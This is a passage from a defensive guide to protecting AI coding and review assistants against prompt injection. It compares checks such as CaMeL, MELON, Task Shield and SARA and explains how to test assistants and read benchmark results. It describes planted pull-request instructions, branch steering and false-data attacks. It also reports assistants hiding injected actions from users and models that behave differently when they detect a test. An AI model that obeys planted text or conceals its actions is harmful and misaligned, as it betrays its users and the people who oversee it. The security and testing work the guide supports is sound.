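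How much a policy reduces task completion depends on how varied the work is. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on longer tasks, including 20 that involve managing GitHub repositories. Progent completed far fewer tasks there, because it is hard to write an accurate policy for a large set of tools. Writing rules for one routine job, such as code review, is easier. Those rules will still stop the assistant from approving something at a developer's genuine request, unless someone has written an exception.

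### Comparing the call with the request

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) replaces the written rules with a model's judgement of whether a call serves the user's goals. The model extracts the instructions from each message, including the assistant's plans and tool results. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each instruction or proposed call contributes to each of the user's requests. If the scores add up to zero, Task Shield blocks the call and reminds the assistant what the user wanted.

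On pull request 312, posting comments plainly serves the developer's request. Approval is less clear, because many people would say approving is part of reviewing, and any score above zero lets the call through. The review request to the false owner would probably pass too, because the developer asked for a second review from the module's owner without naming the owner.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. The assistant completed 69.8% of user tasks under attack, up from 50.1%, perhaps because the reminder returns it to the user's task instead of ending the session. When there was no attack, it completed 73.2% of tasks with Task Shield and 69.1% without it. The difference is four tasks out of 97 in a single run, so it shows only that the check did little harm.

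Jia and colleagues warn that an attacker could adapt to Task Shield, since the model that does the scoring can also be fooled. The check also has little to compare a tool call against when the user's request is vague. If a user asks the assistant to complete everything on a to-do list, the list defines the tasks, so an attacker who can add an item can add a task. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action instead of naming one. A request to "sort this ticket out" also leaves the action to the content.

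### Tracking where the data came from

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents planted text from reaching the model that chooses the calls. It builds on a design by Willison that uses two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
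2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each call, a policy written in code looks at the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

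For pull request 312, the plan would be to fetch the code and description, have the quarantined model write the comments, post them, look up the module's owner and request the review. The planted instruction to approve can't add a step, because the privileged model never reads it. The false owner is harder to block. The note has no effect if the plan takes the name from the ownership file, but if the quarantined model works out the owner from the pull request, it may return the false name. A policy can then reject the name because it is labelled as coming from the contributor's text.

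So the two models alone are not enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows formally that the split prevents injected calls but not injected values, and that labels don't always make up for this. Suppose the developer had asked the assistant to approve the pull request if it found no serious problems. The plan would then contain a legitimate approval step, and the contributor would only need to make the quarantined model report that there were none. The approval call might have no suspicious argument, since the untrusted text affected only whether it ran. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it against assistants that operate a computer through its screen.

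With the labels, a policy could have prevented the Azure DevOps leak by checking who was permitted to read the Payments page before the assistant posted the page's text.

CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the order of steps. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole plan before any tool runs, which could enforce, for example, a rule that no merge happens before a second person approves. If some path through the plan breaks a rule, the software sends that path to the privileged model to repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it will reject some safe plans.

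CaMeL loses most of its usefulness by planning everything in advance. Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the assistant to change its plan after reading something. Every AgentDyn task requires this, and CaMeL completed far fewer tasks there. Debugging is similar to AgentDyn's tasks because a developer rarely knows what to do about a failed build before reading the log.

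### Asking what caused the call

A causal test tries to determine whether the user's request or the untrusted text produced a call. One way is to weaken the text's influence on the assistant and see whether the assistant still proposes the call. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the user's request. It runs the assistant a second time with the same tool results, but with a neutral request to summarise them and follow any instructions they contain. If the original run proposes a call that closely resembles one from the second run, MELON treats it as an attack and stops the assistant.

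The approval of pull request 312 would appear in both runs, so MELON would catch it. The comments should pass, because the assistant has no reason to post any without the developer's request. MELON would probably miss the false owner, because the note contains no instruction for the second run to follow.

On GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.1% to 0.2%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. Stopping the assistant during an attack also leaves some users' tasks unfinished. Under the strongest of the four attacks, the assistant completed 32.9% of users' tasks, compared with 54.1% without MELON. Repeating the user's request after each tool result recovered most of this loss, but MELON's second run still roughly doubles the number of model calls.

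MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the assistant to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks. I agree when the source is a stranger's website, but engineering teams also tell their assistants to follow runbooks and contribution guides. Most of the attacks that MELON missed aimed to influence what the assistant told its user, which a comparison of tool calls doesn't cover. For example, a contributor could use such an attack to get a flattering review.

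### The checks compared on the same tasks

Each of those results comes from a different set-up. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, an August 2026 paper, ran several of the checks on the same tasks and attacks. The table shows its results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Tool Filter and ClawGuard come closest to fixed rules, although both derive the limits from the user's request. The comparison did not include Task Shield or Progent.

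| Check | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 33.3% | 79.0% | 30.9% |
| Tool Filter | 39.5% | 1.6% | 24.4% | 1.1% |
| ClawGuard | 84.1% | 7.0% | 65.5% | 6.6% |
| CaMeL | 71.7% | 0.3% | 49.4% | 0.2% |
| MELON | 80.4% | 0.7% | 58.6% | 0.5% |

CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, but it reduced task completion more than any other check except Tool Filter. The reduction was even larger with GPT-4o-mini, where completion of AgentDyn's tasks fell from 65.0% to 25.3%. The results overstate how well all the checks would work against a determined attacker, because the paper used four fixed wordings for each attack. They overstate it more for checks that rely on a model's judgement than for CaMeL, because CaMeL's planner doesn't read the attack.

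### Influence and authority

Suppose a developer asks for a second review, and the assistant looks up the payments module's owner in the ownership file and requests the review from that person. The file rightly determined who the reviewer would be, but it has no authority to decide that there should be a second review. A causal test measures how much a document influenced a call, not whether anyone authorised it.

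*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests 24 cases in which a user authorises an action, such as a transfer to Alice. In one version the user supplies Alice's account number, and in the other a legitimate banking tool supplies it, but the transfer is identical. A causal score compares how much the user's request and the tool results each contributed to the call. In all 24 cases, and with both models used to calculate the score, the action looked more like an attack when the information came from the tool.

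Sending the money to someone else also made the call look worse, so the score contains some information about attacks, but on average that change moved the score less than the harmless one did. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold high enough to avoid flagging any legitimate action, the score caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other.

The cases were designed to isolate this problem, so the results don't show how often it occurs in practice. The tests included AttriGuard but not MELON. AttriGuard reruns the assistant with the outside text's control weakened. It blocked 47% of the authorised actions and 36% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If the assistant proposes exactly the same call in the rerun, AttriGuard lets it through, and more than half of the unauthorised calls passed this way without reaching its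 stricter second check.

AttriGuard was more useful in complete tasks. On 14 natural tasks with conflicting text in the tool results, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24% of runs without AttriGuard and 3% with it. The assistant went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of the 13 blocks of unauthorised calls, but it did not recover from any of the nine blocks of legitimate calls. Ahad and colleagues also found that, in the version they tested, some blocks caused the next set of tool calls to skip the check. Anyone who installs a policy check should test whether it still runs on the call after a block.

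*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a check called SARA that separates what can influence a tool call from what can authorise it. SARA turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions and their scope. A model reads each tool result without seeing the request and records any actions it finds instructions for, but this record only triggers a closer review. A call with real effects passes that review only if the user's request covers it and its arguments come from the request, earlier authorised calls or safe defaults. A value that first appeared in a planted instruction doesn't become acceptable by appearing again later.

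On pull request 312, SARA should reject the approval and allow a request to the owner named in the ownership file. It might also allow a request to the false owner, because the paper excludes attacks that work purely by supplying false data. The company's rule about the ownership file is more dependable than SARA for that call.

SARA kept attack success at or below 0.63% on both benchmarks with both of the paper's main models. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 6–12 percentage points, compared with 16–40 for CaMeL. SARA also roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process. Checking each argument accounted for much of the protection. Without that step, attack success on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.06% to 2.49%. But SARA still relies on models for its judgements and, according to the paper, offers no formal guarantee.

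### When to ask a person

The software can also stop and ask the developer, who knows whether "review" was meant to include "approve". The confirmation has to show the exact action, the record it affects, all the arguments and the account the assistant is using, and it should also show where the important values came from. "Request review from J. Smith?" looks harmless on its own, but the developer is much more likely to notice a problem if the box adds that the name came from the contributor's description and does not match the ownership file. Ordinary software should produce this text, since a model that has followed a planted instruction may also write a misleading summary.

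*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that sensitive tools support a dry run, a preview, a confirmation and a way to undo the action. The approval should apply only to the call shown on the screen, so if the assistant then changes an argument, the software should ask again.

People stop reading confirmations if they see too many. AgentDyn's tasks take about seven steps, so a developer who gives an assistant 20 such tasks a day and confirms every step would see about 140 requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may approve requests without reading them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". It gives no figures for how often this happens. A company could measure it by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that the user should refuse.

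The Australian guidance recommends that a person approve high-stakes actions, and allows several agents to check one another on moderate ones. For engineering tools, high-stakes actions include releasing to production, merging code, changing a released design, granting access and sending restricted data outside the project. Reading the project's own files and drafting comments don't justify stopping for approval. It also makes sense to ask for approval when a call is merely unusual for the task, such as a pipeline run during a code review. When an automated job runs unattended, the software should hold any call that needs approval until someone can review it.

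A system shouldn't replace a reviewer's approval of a pull request with a confirmation box, because clicking "yes" to the assistant's proposal doesn't show that anyone has read the code.

### Is enforced separation worth its cost?

Security researchers disagree about whether to trust any check that depends on a model's judgement. Those who distrust such checks prefer systems like CaMeL, in which untrusted text can't add a tool call, however persuasive it is. Foerster and colleagues argue that defences based on recognising attacks are fragile, and the success of Ma and colleagues' rewritten attacks supports their argument. Even a low failure rate is a risk when attackers can keep trying, and someone who can open issues on a public repository can easily make 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.63% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 47%.

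Others object that fixed controls stop assistants from completing legitimate tasks. Li and colleagues tested nine well-known defences on AgentDyn with GPT-4o and judged none of them acceptable for real use. Some were insecure, but most of the rest, including CaMeL, blocked too much. The Frontier Model Forum values CaMeL's guarantees but doubts that fixed controls alone can balance security and usefulness, so it recommends adding probabilistic ones, such as classifiers. LivePI's defence also combines the two kinds of control.

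The guarantee also covers only which calls can run. Protecting the values in those calls depends on somebody writing correct policies. Foerster and colleagues accept this limit, and for assistants that click on a screen, they expect any protection of the values to be probabilistic, because a click at a given position has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Their version of CaMeL for such assistants kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

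Better models may reduce the number of failed tasks, since Foerster and colleagues found that stronger planners completed more of them. They won't eliminate failures where the right next step depends on something the planner isn't allowed to read.

The case for enforced separation is stronger for releasing software, merging code and changing permissions. Companies already have set procedures for these jobs, so a fixed plan has few drawbacks, and a single wrong call can do serious damage. To investigate a failed build, however, the assistant has to read the log before it can decide what to do next. A probabilistic check is reasonable there, provided the assistant's credentials allow it only to read and to propose changes.

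The Australian guidance is stricter and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests dividing work between "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, which would suit the failed build. One agent would read the log and propose a fix, and a separate, tightly restricted agent would apply it. The second agent would still have to treat the proposal as untrusted, because the fix may have come from whoever wrote the log.

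## How is an assistant's resistance to prompt injection tested?

To test an assistant, testers plant instructions in the data it reads, give it an ordinary task, and check whether it followed them. Most of the attack success rates in the last few sections came from tests like this on public benchmarks. A company also needs to run its own tests, because the results depend heavily on its assistant's tools, permissions and data.

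### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for much later work. The benchmark simulates four settings (office work, team chat, travel booking and banking), each with its own tools and made-up data. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved as a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

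In every test case, the attack text is placed where an outsider could have written it and the assistant has to read it, such as the body of an email. When the assistant finishes, ordinary code compares the simulated inbox, calendar or bank account with its earlier state. One function checks whether the assistant completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues used code, although a language model judge would have saved work, because an attack that fools the assistant might also fool the judge.

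Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method in *InjecAgent*. They combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In each case, they assume the assistant has already made the right first call, give it a tool result containing the attack, and check which tool it calls next. No tool runs, so the test needs few resources, but it can't show whether a harmful call would have worked on a real system.

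### What newer benchmarks changed

AgentDojo's tasks are fairly short, and an assistant can do well on most of them by ignoring any instruction it finds in its data. AgentDyn's tasks are longer and, as *StepGuard* (2026) notes, include helpful instructions from third parties, so an assistant that ignores all instructions in its data will fail them.

Other researchers have used real systems instead of a simulation. For LivePI, Zhao and colleagues ran an assistant on a virtual machine with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that they controlled. The assistant's software labelled messages from anyone in a group chat as the user's own, a fault that a simulation could easily have missed. Every group-chat attack succeeded, whichever model the assistant used.

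*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to engineering work. For each run, it creates a temporary GitHub repository with a real AI review workflow, opens a pull request containing the attack, inspects the result and deletes the repository. The researchers tried 69 attack routes this way, and 14 worked. They then ran the same routes through three simulated benchmarks. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14 and wrongly predicted success for eight of the other 55. InjecAgent and an older benchmark called ToolEmu missed all 14. The simulations missed attacks mainly because they lacked details of GitHub's build machines that the attacks relied on, such as a file where a credential is stored.

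InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results 80% of the time and AgentDojo 74%, but most of the routes fail, so a test that always predicts failure is usually right. Isbarov and colleagues point out that nobody designed these benchmarks for build pipelines, and that a more detailed simulation of the machine would match live results better.

### Building a company's own test

The team first lists the places where an outsider can write something the assistant will read, and the things the assistant can do with its tools. A code-review assistant might read pull request descriptions, ticket comments, build logs, instruction files and tool descriptions. The team then picks the actions that would do real damage if an outsider triggered them. For this assistant, they could be approving a pull request, starting a production release, copying a restricted wiki page into a public comment, and changing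 a value in an approved requirement. Pairing the five sources with the four forbidden actions gives 20 combinations. Some pairs may be impossible, which is why LivePI has only 169 cases out of a theoretical 420.

An assistant's resistance to prompt injection can depend on where the attack text is placed, so testing one source may not show how it handles another. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, placed identical attack text either in a tool's output or in its description, and tried both on 13 models. For 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the placement changed which one looked safer. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time from the output and 74.6% from the description, while attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time from the output and 6.8% from the description. Invariant Labs had suggested that models give descriptions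 more authority than tool results, but this seems to be true of only some models. For the typical model, testing only the output missed little (the median underestimate was 1.4 percentage points), but a team can't know beforehand whether its own model is an exception.

Isbarov and colleagues found a similar difference in attack success between pull request descriptions and instruction files. One attack on Gemini's review workflow failed in all five runs against each of three models when they put it in the description, but succeeded five times out of five when they put it in an instruction file.

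The team also needs several wordings of each attack. Zhan and colleagues repeated their attacks with a standard opening sentence telling the model to obey. The attack success rate rose from 24% to 47% on GPT-4 but fell from 11% to 3% on Claude 2. Both models are long out of date, but a team that had tested only one wording would have misjudged at least one of them.

The testers next set up an isolated copy of the system. It should have the same model, standing instructions, tools and permission rules as the real one, but with dummy secrets and harmless targets. Its version of the production pipeline can write a line to a file instead of releasing anything, and outgoing messages can go to addresses the testers own. If every dummy secret is a unique string, the testers can search for it afterwards wherever the assistant was able to write. Each run should start from a fresh copy, because a comment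 left over from one attack could influence the next.

Before planting any attacks, the testers give the assistant its normal tasks and record how many it completes. They should also ask it directly to carry out each forbidden action in the isolated copy. If the assistant can't start the pipeline when its user asks, failing to start it under attack is no evidence of resistance. AgentDojo's attacks succeeded more often against more capable models, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed to carry them out. Badly written attacks can also fail when the assistant hasn't resisted them. About 30% of the attacker instructions that Zhan and colleagues first generated left out a detail the tool needed, so the call would have failed anyway, and they had to correct these by hand.

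The testers then run the same tasks with the attacks planted. They judge success from the state of the system: the votes on the pull request, the pipeline's run history, the text of new comments and the values in the requirement. The assistant's own account is not enough, because Lee, Kim and Lee (August 2026) found in *Will the User Ever Know?* that an assistant can carry out an injected action and leave it out of its final reply.

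Some attacks leave no trace in the system's state. Isbarov and colleagues tested one in which a pull request contained a security flaw and an instruction file that steered the reviewer away from it. The attack succeeded if the review didn't mention the flaw, which involved no forbidden call. They used a language model to judge the reviews, then read every reported verdict themselves. Claude found the flaw when they ran the review without the instruction file, which is good evidence that the file caused the omission.

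### What to measure

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attacked runs that achieve the attacker's goal ÷ all attacked runs |
| Task completion without attack | Clean runs in which the assistant completes the user's task ÷ all clean runs |
| Task completion under attack | Attacked runs in which the assistant completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted ÷ all attacked runs |
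| Attempted calls | Attacked runs in which the model proposes a forbidden call ÷ all attacked runs |
| Executed calls | Attacked runs in which a forbidden call runs ÷ all attacked runs |
| Wrongly blocked calls | Legitimate calls that the policy check blocks or holds ÷ all legitimate calls the model proposes |

A team can see which part of the system is protecting it by counting attempted and executed calls separately. For example, a model might propose a forbidden call 60 times in 1,000 attacked runs. The policy check stops 57 of these calls and three run, one of which fails because of a network error. The attempted rate is 6%, the executed rate is 0.3% and the attack success rate is 0.2%. This model is fairly easy to fool, and the policy check stops most of its forbidden calls. A team that looked only at the attack success rate might think the model itself resists injection well, and not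 realise that many more attacks could succeed if someone switched the check off.

When measuring wrongly blocked calls, it helps to count those held for human review separately from those the software refuses. LivePI's defence interrupted nine legitimate calls, holding eight for review and refusing one. Zhao and colleagues warn that their custom rules didn't cover many of the tools used in the legitimate tasks, so a company with more rules may see more interruptions.

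Testers also need to decide how to count runs that crash or produce gibberish. Zhan and colleagues left these runs out of their main figures, because an assistant that fails to produce a usable answer has neither resisted the attack nor followed the injected instructions. Leaving them out raises the attack success rate, so a report should say how many runs were excluded.

When a language model does the judging, its mistakes affect the result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula:

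measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it miscounts as successes × (1 − true rate))

In their example, attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Because it makes different mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The problem is worse when successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge counts 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.1%. Nearly all the reported successes will then be errors, so someone should read each one.

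An overall rate also depends on how many cases the testers wrote for each source. In LivePI, 18 of the 169 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, including all 15 sent through group chat. If the benchmark had included 50 group-chat cases, as it did for email, the assistant's overall rate would have been much higher. Separate rates for each source and each forbidden action avoid this problem and let a team give more weight to a production release than to a stray comment.

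### What zero successes in 1,000 runs would mean

The code-review test has 5 × 4 = 20 combinations of source and forbidden action. Each attack has ten wordings, and each wording is run five times, which makes 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 runs.

Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate could be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For 1,000 runs, that is 0.3%. Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. The same question matters here, because the 0.3% applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an attacker may think of something the testers didn't.

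It also applies only if the 1,000 runs are independent, and repeats of the same attack are not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that when the results in a group always agree, the whole group counts as one observation. Accounting for groups of related questions roughly doubled the margin of error on one common benchmark and roughly tripled it on another. In the GitHub tests by Isbarov and colleagues, all five repeats of every attack gave the same result, so a team may learn little more from five runs than from one.

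| What counts as one independent observation | Number | Upper bound after zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Each wording of each attack | 200 | 1.5% |
| Each combination of source and action | 20 | 14% |

The last row assumes that all ten wordings of an attack would succeed or fail together, which is probably too pessimistic. Most assistants probably fall between the second row and the third. A few repeats are useful because some attacks work only occasionally. If an attack fails five times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 43%. But a team limited to 1,000 runs would usually learn more from 25 wordings with two repeats each than from ten with five.

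### Many attempts at a small chance

The previous section's estimate for an attacker who makes 100 attempts assumes that each attempt has an independent chance p of working. The chance that at least one of K attempts works is then 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If p is 1%, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If p is 0.3%, the best bound that the 1,000 clean runs could support, the chance is still about 26%.

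Real attempts are rarely independent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes experiments by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on an assistant running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The average reached only 80% because some goals remained hard to achieve however often the testers tried. The formula therefore works better for a single goal than for an average over several.

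Two attack success rates are comparable only if both attacks had the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreaking study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study counted its own method as successful if a scoring model could pick a harmful answer out of 392 attempts, but it gave the rival only one attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often don't explain how the success rate was calculated.

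### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

CAISI first tested the model with the attacks included in AgentDojo, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. It then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed these on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Anyone relying on AgentDojo's attacks alone would have thought the model far safer than it was.

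The attack also worked on tasks that had been set aside, so it hadn't merely been fitted to the ones the red team practised on. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about a company's systems. The test covered only one model, from October 2024, and the gap may be smaller for a current one.

A published list of attacks becomes a less reliable test over time because developers can train models and filters on it, as PIGuard's developers did with BIPIA. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this in 2024. They wrote that it is very easy to build a defence against any specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. An old list is still useful for catching mistakes, such as a new version of the assistant falling for an attack that the previous version resisted. Passing the old list is much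 weaker evidence about the assistant's resistance than failing it.

### Human and automated red teaming

In red teaming, people or software play the attacker and adapt their attacks to what works. For an accurate result, the red team should know which tools, instructions and defences the assistant has, since a real attacker may find out.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest run by the company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Each model faced an average of about 19,000 attempts, and one success in 19,000 would be an excellent record. The large differences CAISI found between models are more informative. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was much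 less common. A team collecting attacks for its own tests should therefore prefer those that have worked on a resistant model.

Software can try far more variations of an attack than a small company's staff could. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts two methods from jailbreaking research and tests them on 80 AgentDojo cases. In the first, a language model writes an attack, a second model scores the assistant's response, and the software keeps revising the most promising attempts. The second method uses the target model's internal calculations to choose the attack text piece by piece, so it works only on models whose weights are available. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the first method succeeded 45.2% of the time and the second 24.1%.

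The attack-writing method succeeded only about 5% of the time against GPT-5, although at least one of four attempts worked in 30% of cases. Four attempts at 5% can't add up to more than 20%, so the two figures evidently count attempts differently. Attacks that the method developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, so a team can't assume that results from red teaming a cheaper model hold for the one it uses.

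The model used to write the attacks also affects the result. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger models wrote better attacks, but that models with strong safety training sometimes refused to write any. A low success rate may be due only to such refusals, so testers should count them.

People are probably better at noticing an odd feature of a company's workflow, such as a bot that treats any comment from a certain account as an order, while software is better at finding the wording that exploits it. A company with a small budget could have a few engineers spend a day looking for such features and then let software vary the attacks overnight. The successful attacks go into the fixed list for the next round, which the company should keep private.

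### When the model recognises the test

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that AI agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A model that detects signs of an injection test might act more cautiously than usual, which would make the assistant look safer than it is. It might instead follow a planted instruction because nothing real appears to be at stake, which would make the assistant look less safe than it is.

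Testers can at least remove obvious clues that the assistant is being tested, such as a repository called "injection-test", a password like "dummy123" or a project with a single ticket. Old project records with the real secrets replaced are more convincing than invented ones. Testers can also compare how the assistant handles the same ordinary tasks in the test copy and in real use. If it asks for confirmation much more often in the copy, it may have noticed the difference. If the model writes out its reasoning, testers can search it for remarks about being tested, but a lack of such remarks is only weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed.

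A policy check written in ordinary code applies the same rules whether or not anyone is testing it. Testers can send forbidden calls straight to the check, without waiting for an attack to fool the model, and see whether it stops them all. The result covers only the check, but it doesn't depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. The team should repeat the test whenever any of these changes, including when a supplier revises a tool's description. Suppliers sometimes update hosted models without the customer doing anything, so it makes sense to test on a schedule as well.

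To see whether a change weakened the assistant's resistance, the team should run the same cases before and after the change and compare the results case by case. Miller shows that this gives a more precise answer than comparing two overall rates, because some cases are easy for both versions and others are hard for both. He also advises against reducing a model's randomness just to get steadier results. The assistant should be tested with the settings it has in real use.

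Running all 1,000 cases after every small edit to the instructions may cost too much. A reasonable quick check is to run each of the 20 combinations once, using the attack wording that has come closest to working. This would catch a serious mistake, such as accidentally switching off the policy check. It would probably miss a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 3%, so a new model or tool still needs the full set.

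## How resistant are current models and engineering assistants?

The strongest current models don't follow most planted instructions in tests, and in a few they followed none. The assistants built on them are less predictable, because a fault in the surrounding software can let an attack succeed whichever model is running.

### What Anthropic's system cards show

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model. Some of Anthropic's cards give prompt-injection results by type of task, number of attempts, and whether extra safeguards were switched on.

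In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a coding environment without added safeguards, according to VentureBeat. It did much worse when it worked through a graphical interface by clicking and typing. The coding test is closer to how an engineering assistant works when it calls tools with named arguments, and the graphical test is closer to how one works when it operates an old design program through its windows.

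Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read the card for the next-generation models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports a coding test with adaptive attacks and 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives two results for it, one of them from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the public red-teaming contest described earlier.

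| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen use, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen use, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen use, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
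| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |

Only some of these rows can be compared. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were given the same coding test, so the drop from 2.09% to 0.41% probably reflects a real improvement. The Gray Swan results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which also show a drop, are comparable for the same reason. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.6 in the coding rows, more likely because the attacks were harder than because the model was easier to fool, though these figures can't confirm this.

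The screen-use results may also rest on very few scenarios. The two 200-attempt rates match 11/14 and 8/14 exactly. If there were only 14 scenarios, the results with and without safeguards differed by just three, which could easily be chance. Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios are all independent.

The autumn system cards support this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model to date on its external injection benchmark. If that benchmark is the Gray Swan test, unchanged since July, Mythos 5.1 must have scored below Opus 5's 2.0%. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for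 Opus 5.5 makes a slightly weaker claim, that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. Opus 5's figures are therefore a reasonable guide to Opus 5.5 on those tests.

The Opus 5.5 card also shows that a model can resist injection without being cautious in general. In tests of coding and computer use without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. Those requests come from the person using the model, so this is a weakness to misuse rather than to injection.

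### A test across several developers

*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, tests models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others on the same cases. (The text-cleaning defence discussed earlier is a different PromptArmor.) The company took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and planted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. Code, rather than a model, determines whether an attack succeeded.

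These are some of the 22 results, with five attempts, every model at medium effort, and PromptArmor's own 95% margins:

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
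| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Opus 5.5, and a newer version isn't necessarily safer. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did clearly worse than Kimi K3.

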